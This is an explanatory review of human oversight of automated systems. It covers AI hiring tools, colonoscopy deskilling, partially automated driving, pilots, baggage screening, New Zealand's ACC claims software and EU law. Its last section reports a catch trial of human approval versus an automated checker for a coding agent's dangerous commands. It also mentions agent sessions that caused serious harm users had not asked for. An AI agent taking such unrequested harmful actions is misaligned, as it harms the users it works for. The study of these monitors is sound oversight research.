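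The evidence on effort doesn't quite fit the title either. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, and opened about as many of its sections. The group with the weaker tool stood out by taking ten seconds longer. They may have been more careful, or they may have spent the time puzzling over recommendations that looked wrong. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the two groups.

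Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. A recruiter who accepted everything the better tool recommended would have scored 85%, not 74.4%. According to the published figures, recruiters overruled that tool 26 times in 100. To end up at 74.4%, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its 85 right answers, so overruling the tool did much more damage than complacency.

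The same calculation for the weaker tool implies that its users corrected about 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The figures for how often recruiters followed the tools may therefore be only approximate.

Collins also doubts that accuracy caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions said that the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording. If so, an organisation could describe a good tool more modestly instead of making it worse.

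The weaker tool helped mainly experienced recruiters, who gained less from the perfect tool than inexperienced recruiters did. Dell'Acqua suggests that experts are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the tool is often wrong but hurts when it isn't.

These results give little support for deliberately choosing a weaker tool, an option that Zerilli and colleagues treated with great caution. In the model, a person who makes an effort gets the right answer, but these recruiters were less accurate than the better tool even when they worked alone. Removing the person would have raised accuracy by about ten points. A weaker tool makes more sense where an attentive person is much better than the tool or has important information that it lacks. Even then, its users may need more time, as these recruiters did.

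### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Recruiters who worked for an hour had no time to lose their skills. A study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, comes closer to testing for skill loss. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and researchers often judge doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen during the examination.

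Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021, and from then on doctors used it or not depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

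The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (8 compared with 6), though these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

The before-and-after design does not rule out other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose their skill in three months. Zhou added that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find.

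The patients also differed between the two periods. One known difference, a rise in the share of men from 38% to 45%, should have increased detection, because men were more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that detection fell.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at centres that had started with higher rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. The larger fall may partly be chance, because a centre that does unusually well for three months will tend to do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

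After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 648 of the next 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, so lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the fall. A change of habit, such as waiting for the software's marks instead of searching, seems more plausible. An experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some support, since doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Such a habit would be close to complacency, but it would carry over into examinations done without the AI.

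A newer trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

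| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

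The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which are the main evidence on each side.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

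Two other studies found no harm to unaided work. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later independent examinations. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

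If the Polish result is right, trials may also have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors in such trials may have done worse than usual without AI because they had grown used to having it. Zhou finds this difficult to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI. A three-month trial of AI at Zhou's hospital found no significant benefit.

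### Scheduled work without AI

One remedy for fading skill is to switch the AI off at planned times. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "AI-off practice" during routine work or in a simulator. They also suggest measuring each doctor's performance separately with and without AI. In the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees.

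van de Sande and colleagues do not regard every loss of skill as harmful. A doctor who no longer has to search each frame for polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong.

No trial appears to have tested scheduled AI-off work as a remedy. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues compare their result with pilots' loss of manual skill, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real and then to find ways to reduce it. The Polish centres came close to testing scheduled AI-off work by accident, with discouraging results. Their doctors worked without AI almost half the time, far more than any hospital would be likely to schedule for practice, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

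A planned version might still work. The Polish doctors did ordinary examinations on days without AI, and nobody had asked them to use those days to practise searching. Feedback on what they had missed might help, as might longer stretches without AI. A trial could randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work, with and without feedback, and compare their unaided detection rates every few months.

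Based on the Norwegian figures, the less experienced doctors would find a polyp in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations if they did a tenth of their colonoscopies without AI. This estimate assumes that AI raises their detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not rise with AI, so the trial provides no evidence that they would find polyps in fewer patients without it.

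## Observation of drivers, pilots and airport screeners

Drivers of partly automated cars, airline pilots and baggage screeners spend far more of their time watching for rare events than doctors who examine a bowel themselves with help from software. They also do this work for years, so records of it can reveal habits that a two-hour experiment would miss.

### Cars that steer while the driver watches

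Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Zerilli and colleagues listed it among the arrangements to avoid.

Critics fear Level 2 more than weaker or stronger automation. A driver using ordinary cruise control still has to steer, which is hard to do without looking at the road, and a passenger in a robotaxi doesn't need to look at all. With Level 2, a driver can look away repeatedly without anything going wrong, and then have only a few seconds to prevent a crash. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University quoted in WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*, expects people who take their hands off the wheel to take their minds off driving too.

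*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| | Groups of drivers | Difference with automation on | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | 0.04 lower | 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower |
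| Looking away from the road | 17 | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side activities, in simulators | 3 | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side activities, on real roads | 7 | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

On average, supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it. The firmest result is that drivers looked away more, both in simulators and on real roads. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in the studies of gaze, but did find signs of it in the studies of workload and side activities.

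The evidence that drivers do more side activities, such as texting, when automation is on comes mainly from three groups tested in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. On real roads, the difference could be due to chance. But in most of the road studies, researchers were watching the drivers or had restricted their phone use, which would hide much of any effect. In two of the studies, only drivers already used to such systems did more side activities with the automation on, so tests on beginners may understate the problem.

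Crash records don't yet show whether any of this makes Level 2 cars more dangerous. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates. Perhaps smoother driving offset drivers' reduced attention, or perhaps owners seldom switched the system on. The cars were also old, from model years 2013 to 2019.

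Crash counts are even harder to interpret. US carmakers must report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while no other carmaker reported more than 99. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of one fatal crash from a post on an owners' forum. The counts therefore depend heavily on which companies find out about their crashes, and they don't include the distance people drove with the system on.

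### What one crash can establish

The crash that Ford learned about from the forum happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at about 75 miles an hour using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

The NTSB could reconstruct what the driver was looking at, which investigators usually can't. A camera on the steering column had recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds:

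- 1.4 seconds at the centre screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1.6 seconds at the screen, then 0.4 at the road
- 1 second at the screen, then 0.2 at the road

The driver had been following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a car ahead had swerved around it in time.

The car had also sounded two warnings about looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds it gave none and classified the driver as attentive. Its software warned the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the count. None of the driver's glances at the screen lasted longer than the two seconds that US guidelines allow for in-car displays, so the danger came from repeated glances.

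Case reports are useful for exposing a design fault like this, because one clear example is enough. Investigators found another such fault after a second BlueCruise crash, which happened in Philadelphia a week after the first. They had a stand-in driver in a similar car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, and the camera software recorded the driver as looking at the road.

The investigation also showed that the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, a limit Ford chose to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking still works at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to respond reliably in such conditions. According to *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal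 SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026), Ford pointed out that investigators had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. If so, the car worked as designed but still needed the driver to watch the road, and the driver wasn't looking.

It is harder to establish why the driver wasn't looking. The NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation, citing the glances, the earlier warnings and evidence that the driver understood the system. These are better grounds for inferring complacency than the missed Honda alone, the kind of inference Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. But people also stare at navigation screens while steering, so nobody can know whether this driver would have looked up sooner without the automation. The meta-analysis makes it more plausible that the driver would have, since it found that drivers looked at their instruments and screens more with automation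 on, but that is evidence about drivers in general.

The module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected saved no data about the crash. Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, though its driver was probably very drunk. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver had also been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. No investigator could determine how much of that crash was due to automation.

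A report on a fatal crash also cannot show how often drivers look away without crashing. Early accounts of crashes are even less reliable. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in 2026 and killed a resident, the driver told deputies that a driver-assistance system had been on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators later found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that five crashes, with three deaths, led US regulators to investigate Comma AI's openpilot devices. The Texas case is a reason to wait before drawing lessons from those crashes.

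After San Antonio, the NTSB asked Ford for a monitor that adds up short glances away from the road over a longer period. The European car-safety programme Euro NCAP already rewards this. Under its standard, the monitor should detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Drivers would find it harder to satisfy such a monitor with quick glances at the road, but they would still have nothing to do except watch. The driver in San Antonio had gone back to the screen after two warnings.

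### Steering together or taking turns

A carmaker could instead use shared control, in which the driver and the car steer at the same time. BlueCruise uses traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. In the most studied version of shared control, called haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the car's planned path. The driver feels the force and can follow it or push against it.

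*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate that Abbink and one of his co-authors had held in classrooms for ten years. Abbink, who favors shared control, argues that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, so the driver will sometimes have to intervene, and someone who is already steering can do that much faster than someone who is only watching. Drivers with their hands on a guided wheel also feel what the car is about to do, and so learn its limits. Abbink's best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers using shared control stayed on the road, while all of those using traded control ran off it.

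De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that people who are kept in control still make mistakes. In a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian, drivers sharing control sometimes hit the pedestrian even when the car was steering correctly, because they did not follow its steering. De Winter calculated how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. There would be 10 if the car steered alone, 55 if it shared control and guided the driver strongly, and 228 if it shared control and guided the driver weakly. The car steering alone would still have the fewest collisions if it steered correctly only 75% of the time.

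These numbers strongly support letting a car act alone in the last second before a crash, when people are too slow. Abbink accepts automatic emergency braking and steering, and objects only to having a person supervise routine driving. The simulator study also supports Abbink on one point, since traded control led to more collisions when the automation did nothing, as in San Antonio, or steered the wrong way.

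In ordinary driving, the measured benefits of shared control are modest. In one simulator study, drivers strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with a guided wheel and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which offsets some of the safety gain. A driver can also hold a guided wheel while reading a screen. In the closing part of the paper, Petermeijer points out that there is little evidence that keeping drivers physically engaged also keeps their attention on the road.

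As a compromise, Petermeijer proposes that the driver and car trade control in simple surroundings, where the car can give plenty of notice before the driver must take over, and share control in moderately complex ones, where it can't. The driver would take full control in the most difficult traffic. Mercedes-Benz offers a system close to the first arrangement. It works on certain motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour and gives ten seconds' warning before the driver must take over, so the driver may read until then. This arrangement resembles the complementary coupling that Zerilli and colleagues recommended.

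Shared control is closer to supplementary coupling, which they reserved for weak tools, and Abbink considers today's cars weak tools. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good the cars are, and the answer will change as they improve. The compromise is a hypothesis, based mostly on simulator studies. In a test-track study that used the same steering software for both arrangements, drivers preferred shared control, but their preference doesn't show that it is safer.

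### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Abbink thinks traded control works better in aircraft because pilots are selected, trained and paired, and usually have more time to respond. But airline pilots now get little practice at flying by hand. Regulators recommend returning control to them from time to time, so this remedy is more established in aviation than in most other fields.

Manual control skill fades with disuse but comes back fairly quickly. In a 1958 laboratory experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, volunteers practised keeping a model aeroplane level and on target for either one or eight hours. Those who returned after a year or two did worse than before for about 15 minutes, then recovered. That delay is acceptable in training but far too long when the autopilot has just disconnected in bad weather.

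The evidence from working pilots is weaker, because nobody randomly assigns them to years of flying with automation. Short-haul pilots flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and some of the gap may exist because the long-haul pilots had never flown much by hand, rather than because they had forgotten how. A convincing study would have to follow two groups over time, one of which agreed not to practise, and few airlines would allow that.

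Flying without automation also takes thinking skills, which may fade more easily than manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in handling the controls and scanning the instruments were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

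The experiment tested only 16 pilots and had no measurements from earlier in their careers, so it can't show that automation caused the weakness. If the pattern is right, though, it affects what pilots should practise, because switching off the autopilot on a clear day while keeping the map display mainly exercises the skill that held up better.

In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert asking airlines to "permit and encourage manual flight operations" when conditions allow. It suggested that pilots at least periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. FAA guidance from 2022 on managing an aircraft's flight path also advises airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually. Both documents are advisory and leave the amount of practice to the airline.

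De Winter and colleagues cite no study of whether the 2017 alert changed how much pilots fly by hand, or how well. Such a study looks feasible, because aircraft already record when the autopilot is on and airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators. An airline could randomly assign pilots to hand-fly one arrival a week or one a month, then compare their handling and navigation after a year. That would also show how little practice is enough, which nobody has established for pilots or for people in other jobs.

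Hand-flying adds some risk, but pilots can choose a quiet airport and good weather, a second pilot watches, and they can turn the autopilot back on at the press of a button. These safeguards keep the risk of practice low, much as checks by the AI did in the model of hand-back. However, pilots know when they will take over, so they practise flying but don't practise noticing that the autopilot has gone wrong.

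### False weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners, who search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, practise noticing them many times a week. Almost every bag is harmless, so screeners have the same difficulty as people who oversee automatic systems, although that is not mainly what screeners do. If one bag in a million held a bomb and a screener checked 200 bags an hour, the screener would see a bomb about once in 5,000 hours.

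Threat image projection makes threats common by inserting stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. Each planted weapon is a catch trial. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows a message that the weapon was planted and removes it so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener clears the bag, the software shows a message that they missed a planted weapon. With a weapon planted in one of every 50 bags, a screener who checks 200 bags an hour would see four an hour.

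People are much more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Rare road hazards are also easy to miss. The NTSB describes an experiment in which viewers watched brief clips of driving. Only 1% of the scenes held a hazard, and viewers missed 57% of even the sudden, obvious ones.

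Some of the misses in such experiments come from haste. When other researchers let volunteers correct their last answer, the volunteers found many more of the rare targets in simple images, though the problem persisted with images of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice helped. Volunteers searched simulated bags in which weapons were common and got immediate feedback. They then did better for a while on bags in which weapons were rare, without feedback. Ten minutes at the gauges had a similar effect in the hand-back experiments.

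Making weapons appear more often mainly makes people readier to report one, so they also raise more false alarms. At an airport, this means opening more harmless bags, which is probably worthwhile when looking for bombs.

Planted weapons also let an airport measure how well its screeners detect threats. In a 2016 study, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of such data from working screeners. Screeners caught fewer planted weapons on longer shifts with many bags a minute, and the decline began within the first ten minutes. So planted weapons alone don't keep screeners fully alert, and managers still need to limit how long screeners work at a busy machine. The system already used planted images, so the study does not show how much worse screeners would have done without them.

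A common objection is that screeners learn to recognize planted images instead of weapons. A stored image may have edges that don't blend in, or may appear where no real object could be, and a small library soon repeats its images. Suppose a screener catches 60% of real weapons. If a third of the planted ones have flaws the screener always notices, and the screener catches 60% of the others, the recorded score is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 73%, and the airport would overestimate how well its screeners detect real weapons.

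The planted images might still help, since a screener has to look at the screen to spot even a clumsy fake. But looking for a fake's bad edges is different from looking for a bomb. An airport can measure the difference by sending staff through with dummy weapons in real bags and comparing the detection rate with the rate for planted images. It could also run these covert tests with image projection on at some checkpoints and off at others, to test directly whether the planted images help screeners find real objects.

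### Planted failures or real work

Zerilli and colleagues worried that catch trials would make the system less reliable. Image projection mostly avoids this because the software removes the false weapon before anyone acts on it, though it adds a few seconds and some false alarms. Handing real work back to people causes errors, which in the model of hand-back outweighed the benefit once the machine was good enough. As machines improve, catch trials should therefore be more likely than hand-back to remain worthwhile. Employers can also run them as often as they like, however rarely the machine fails.

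Testing people with fake threats requires a task that can be paused and actions that can be undone. A bag can wait on the belt while the screener takes another look. A carmaker could not safely project a stopped Honda onto the road ahead of a driver going 75 miles an hour, because a driver who responded correctly would brake hard or swerve in front of real traffic. It could instead show a harmless symbol on the windscreen for the driver to acknowledge, but drivers might learn to watch for the symbol and not the road. Pilots can safely face realistic failures in simulators, but they know there that a failure is probably coming.

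Catch trials also give people practice at only part of the job. A screener who spots a weapon can stop the belt and call for help, but a pilot who notices a failed autopilot must then fly the aircraft, and a year of planted warnings would not maintain that skill. People need turns at the real task, or a good simulation of it, when taking over is difficult. If the difficult part is noticing and someone else can deal with the problem, planted failures probably take fewer resources, and they leave a record of how many the person missed.

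## Observation of claims offices and users of AI agents

Office work gives designers more freedom than driving or baggage screening does, because most decisions can wait a day and staff can reverse many of them. Zerilli and colleagues took their model case from an office, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays for treatment and lost earnings after injuries in New Zealand, whoever was at fault. They assessed ACC's claims software from the plans, before it had produced results. The software went live in September 2018, and ACC has since released some figures.

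### One claim, three checkpoints

Suppose someone cuts a hand on a kitchen knife, and the clinic that stitches it sends ACC a claim form. At the first checkpoint, the software confirms that the form is complete. At the second, it searches the accident description for words that match a known type of claim. A claim that fails either check goes to a member of staff.

At the third checkpoint, a statistical model based on 12 million earlier claims estimates how likely ACC would be to accept this one. If the probability is high enough, the software accepts the claim. If it isn't, a second model scores the claim's complexity, and the software accepts the claim if that score is low. The software would probably accept the claim for the cut hand based on the first model. A claim for several severe injuries and post-traumatic stress after a car crash would probably score as complex, so staff would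 decide it.

ACC's *Claims approval technical summary* states that the software "cannot decline claims". A mistake by the software therefore costs ACC money but doesn't leave an injured person without treatment, which is why Zerilli and colleagues considered the stakes low. New Zealand's rules already favoured acceptance. Under ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy*, a claim counts as accepted if ACC misses the legal deadline for deciding it. The task is also easier than it sounds. ACC accepted about 96% of claims before it had the software, so a program that accepted every claim would have matched the staff's decisions about 96% of the time.

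Zerilli and colleagues credited the design with division of labour, complementarity and context-sensitivity, three of their six principles, but not with dynamism.

### Acceptance rates and errors

Two internal reviews, which ACC (2022) released in response to an information request, cover the first two years. Specialist claims, such as those for hearing loss, make up about 5% of the total and always go to staff. The software at first accepted 70% of the rest. That left the assessors with too much work, so ACC lowered the probability required for acceptance after four weeks and again in early 2019, when the share accepted reached 90%. It rose to 95% during the 2020 lockdown, fell to 93% afterwards and was back at 95% by December.

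So ACC did change the division of work over time, but to suit the workload and not to keep assessors alert or in practice. Staff also handled more claims than these percentages suggest. At the end of 2020, only about 65% of all claims went through with no human work, because many forms needed attention before the software could decide.

Each week, staff check about 650 of the claims the software has accepted. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found 7 wrong acceptances, or about one in 5,300. If the checked claims were typical, the software wrongly accepted about 220 of the 1.18 million claims it handled in its first year. Because this estimate is based on only seven errors, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

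This is close to the reliability that Zerilli and colleagues wanted before leaving a machine unwatched, but the error count is probably too low. An error is counted only if a checker flags the claim and an assessor then declines it. ACC's *Complete cover decision QA check* tells checkers to judge the decision from the data entered at registration, without auditing that data, so they could easily miss a claim based on mistyped or untrue information.

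People also tend to stop paying attention in jobs like the checkers', where almost every claim is fine. If the checkers catch a third of wrong acceptances, the same share of the computer's misses that the volunteers at the gauges caught, the true rate of wrong acceptances is about one in 1,800. If they catch a tenth, it is about one in 530. Either rate may be tolerable for mistakes that only cost money. ACC could test its checkers by adding a few invalid claims to each week's batch, as airports do with images of weapons, and withdrawing them before anyone pays.

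The 2019 count also predates the rise to 95%. The model gives lower probabilities to the extra claims that the software accepts at that setting, so more of them are probably wrong. The 2020 review reported an error rate still far below 30 in 20,000, the level at which ACC would rebuild the models, but advised against lowering the required probability any further.

Other mistakes showed up only in the totals. The software also sorts accidents into categories, such as the cause and the sport involved. One model reduced "bit" to "bite", so it recorded some people hit by "a bit of" something as injured by an animal. Such errors hardly matter to the injured person, but they distorted the figures that ACC used to judge whether its injury prevention programmes were worth the money. In 2019 ACC changed 31 of the 229 category models. Later models also use some of these categories, so an error in one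 automated part can spread unnoticed to the next.

### The work left for staff

Processing every claim by hand had taken 60 staff, according to eHealthNews.nz. The software took over the easy claims, so the average claim left for assessors was harder. Suppose ACC should decline 40 of every 1,000 claims, roughly the share it declined before the launch. At the 95% setting, the software accepts about 902 and leaves 98 for assessors. If all 40 invalid claims are among those 98, an assessor who used to decline one claim in 25 would now decline about two in five.

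This should make it easier to stay alert, as with the mammograms that remain after an AI has cleared the low-risk ones. But assessors also see fewer ordinary claims to compare with a doubtful one. They know that the software did not accept any of the claims they see, and may treat that as a reason for suspicion. That would be automation bias, and it could lead assessors to refuse claims wrongly even though the software cannot refuse any. To test for it, ACC could mix in some claims that the software would have accepted and count how many of them the assessors decline.

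The Office of the Auditor-General's *Improving and assuring the quality of case management interactions* explains that ACC meant the automation to free staff for people with greater needs. There is little sign that those people have benefited. RNZ (2022) reported that the average time people spent on weekly compensation had been rising since early 2018, but the rise began before the software went live, so it is poor evidence that automatic acceptance did harm. The politician Michael Woodhouse complained that ACC could not compare its new case management system with the old one because it had not set up comparable measures. Finity Consulting's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025) found that ACC's rehabilitation of injured people had declined, and attributed this to a loss of focus on managing claims, inconsistent processes and weak incentives.

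ACC's software can accept claims but not decline them, and this protection also ends once ACC has accepted the claim. Other models then predict whether the person will need weekly compensation or help at home. If the predicted need is low, nobody at ACC actively manages the claim until the injured person or a doctor gets in touch. Most people with a cut hand need nothing more, but a model that underestimates a serious injury could delay someone's recovery. Finity recommended that ACC measure how well its triage tool sorts people.

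Mistakes are more serious for people who have been on compensation for a long time, because they can end someone's income. Libatique reports in *ACC faces scrutiny over long-term exits and AI use* that ACC now uses AI to flag some of these people for review. Staff make the final decision. ACC could not accurately determine the main reason for 5,333 of the 10,682 exits from the long-term pool over one year. Without those reasons, it would be difficult to tell whether a flag makes staff more likely to end support that a person still needs.

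### Laws that require a person

In the European Union, software like ACC's would need a legal basis. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for health data, which injury claims contain.

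An EU version of the system would therefore probably need a statute, but the article would not require staff to review every acceptance. Where an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A right to human review on request fits ACC's design fairly well, because people mostly contest refusals, which staff already make. The right works better if people can see how the decision was made. ACC's *Explaining your claim information* tells claimants how to read the scores and rules that affected their claim. ACC was less open in 2017. Scoop's *ACC’s computer-aided decision-making questioned* reports that James Maclaurin, later a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the details of an earlier prediction tool as sketchy.

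A decision divided between people and software can still fall under Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company calculating credit scores makes an automated decision itself if lenders draw strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a passport gate if its rejection were enough to turn a traveller away. A border agency could avoid this by letting the gate admit travellers and sending everyone it rejects to an officer, much as ACC sends doubtful claims to staff. Adding a person who approves whatever the software produces would not help, because EU regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

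Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight, fits complementary coupling less well. The article covers high-risk systems, which generally include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system.

Article 14 and complementary coupling may be compatible if different people handle the cases and oversee the software. The Act requires oversight to suit the risk and context, but it does not require caseworkers to do the overseeing. An agency could keep caseworkers away from the automated part and give a separate team the power to sample results, reverse them, adjust thresholds and switch the software off. It is not yet clear whether courts would accept oversight by sampling.

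The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out a face in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The research on shared monitoring that Zerilli and colleagues cited suggests the second person may add little.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agency planning its oversight should check which date now applies to its type of system.

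A law can also require a person for good reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) treat a responsible human signatory as a fixed requirement, but leave it to experiments to determine whether any safeguard improves judgement. They propose that a language model extract figures such as loan balances, while an accountant chooses between disputed assumptions and signs the conclusion. They have not tested whether this produces better accounts.

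### Approving every command

People who use AI agents face a similar choice between checking each step and letting the agent work on its own. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by reading files, editing code and running commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each edit or command unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

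Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine, so the rate doesn't prove inattention. To test for it, Anthropic ran a catch trial with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated checker, a separate program that blocks risky actions. The table combines both sets of results.

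| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the checker blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone, so the testers' approval added almost no protection.

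Real developers may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed. By the earlier calculation, it was rational for the testers not to check. The trial also doesn't show how many safe commands the checker blocks. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose which arrangement to use, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

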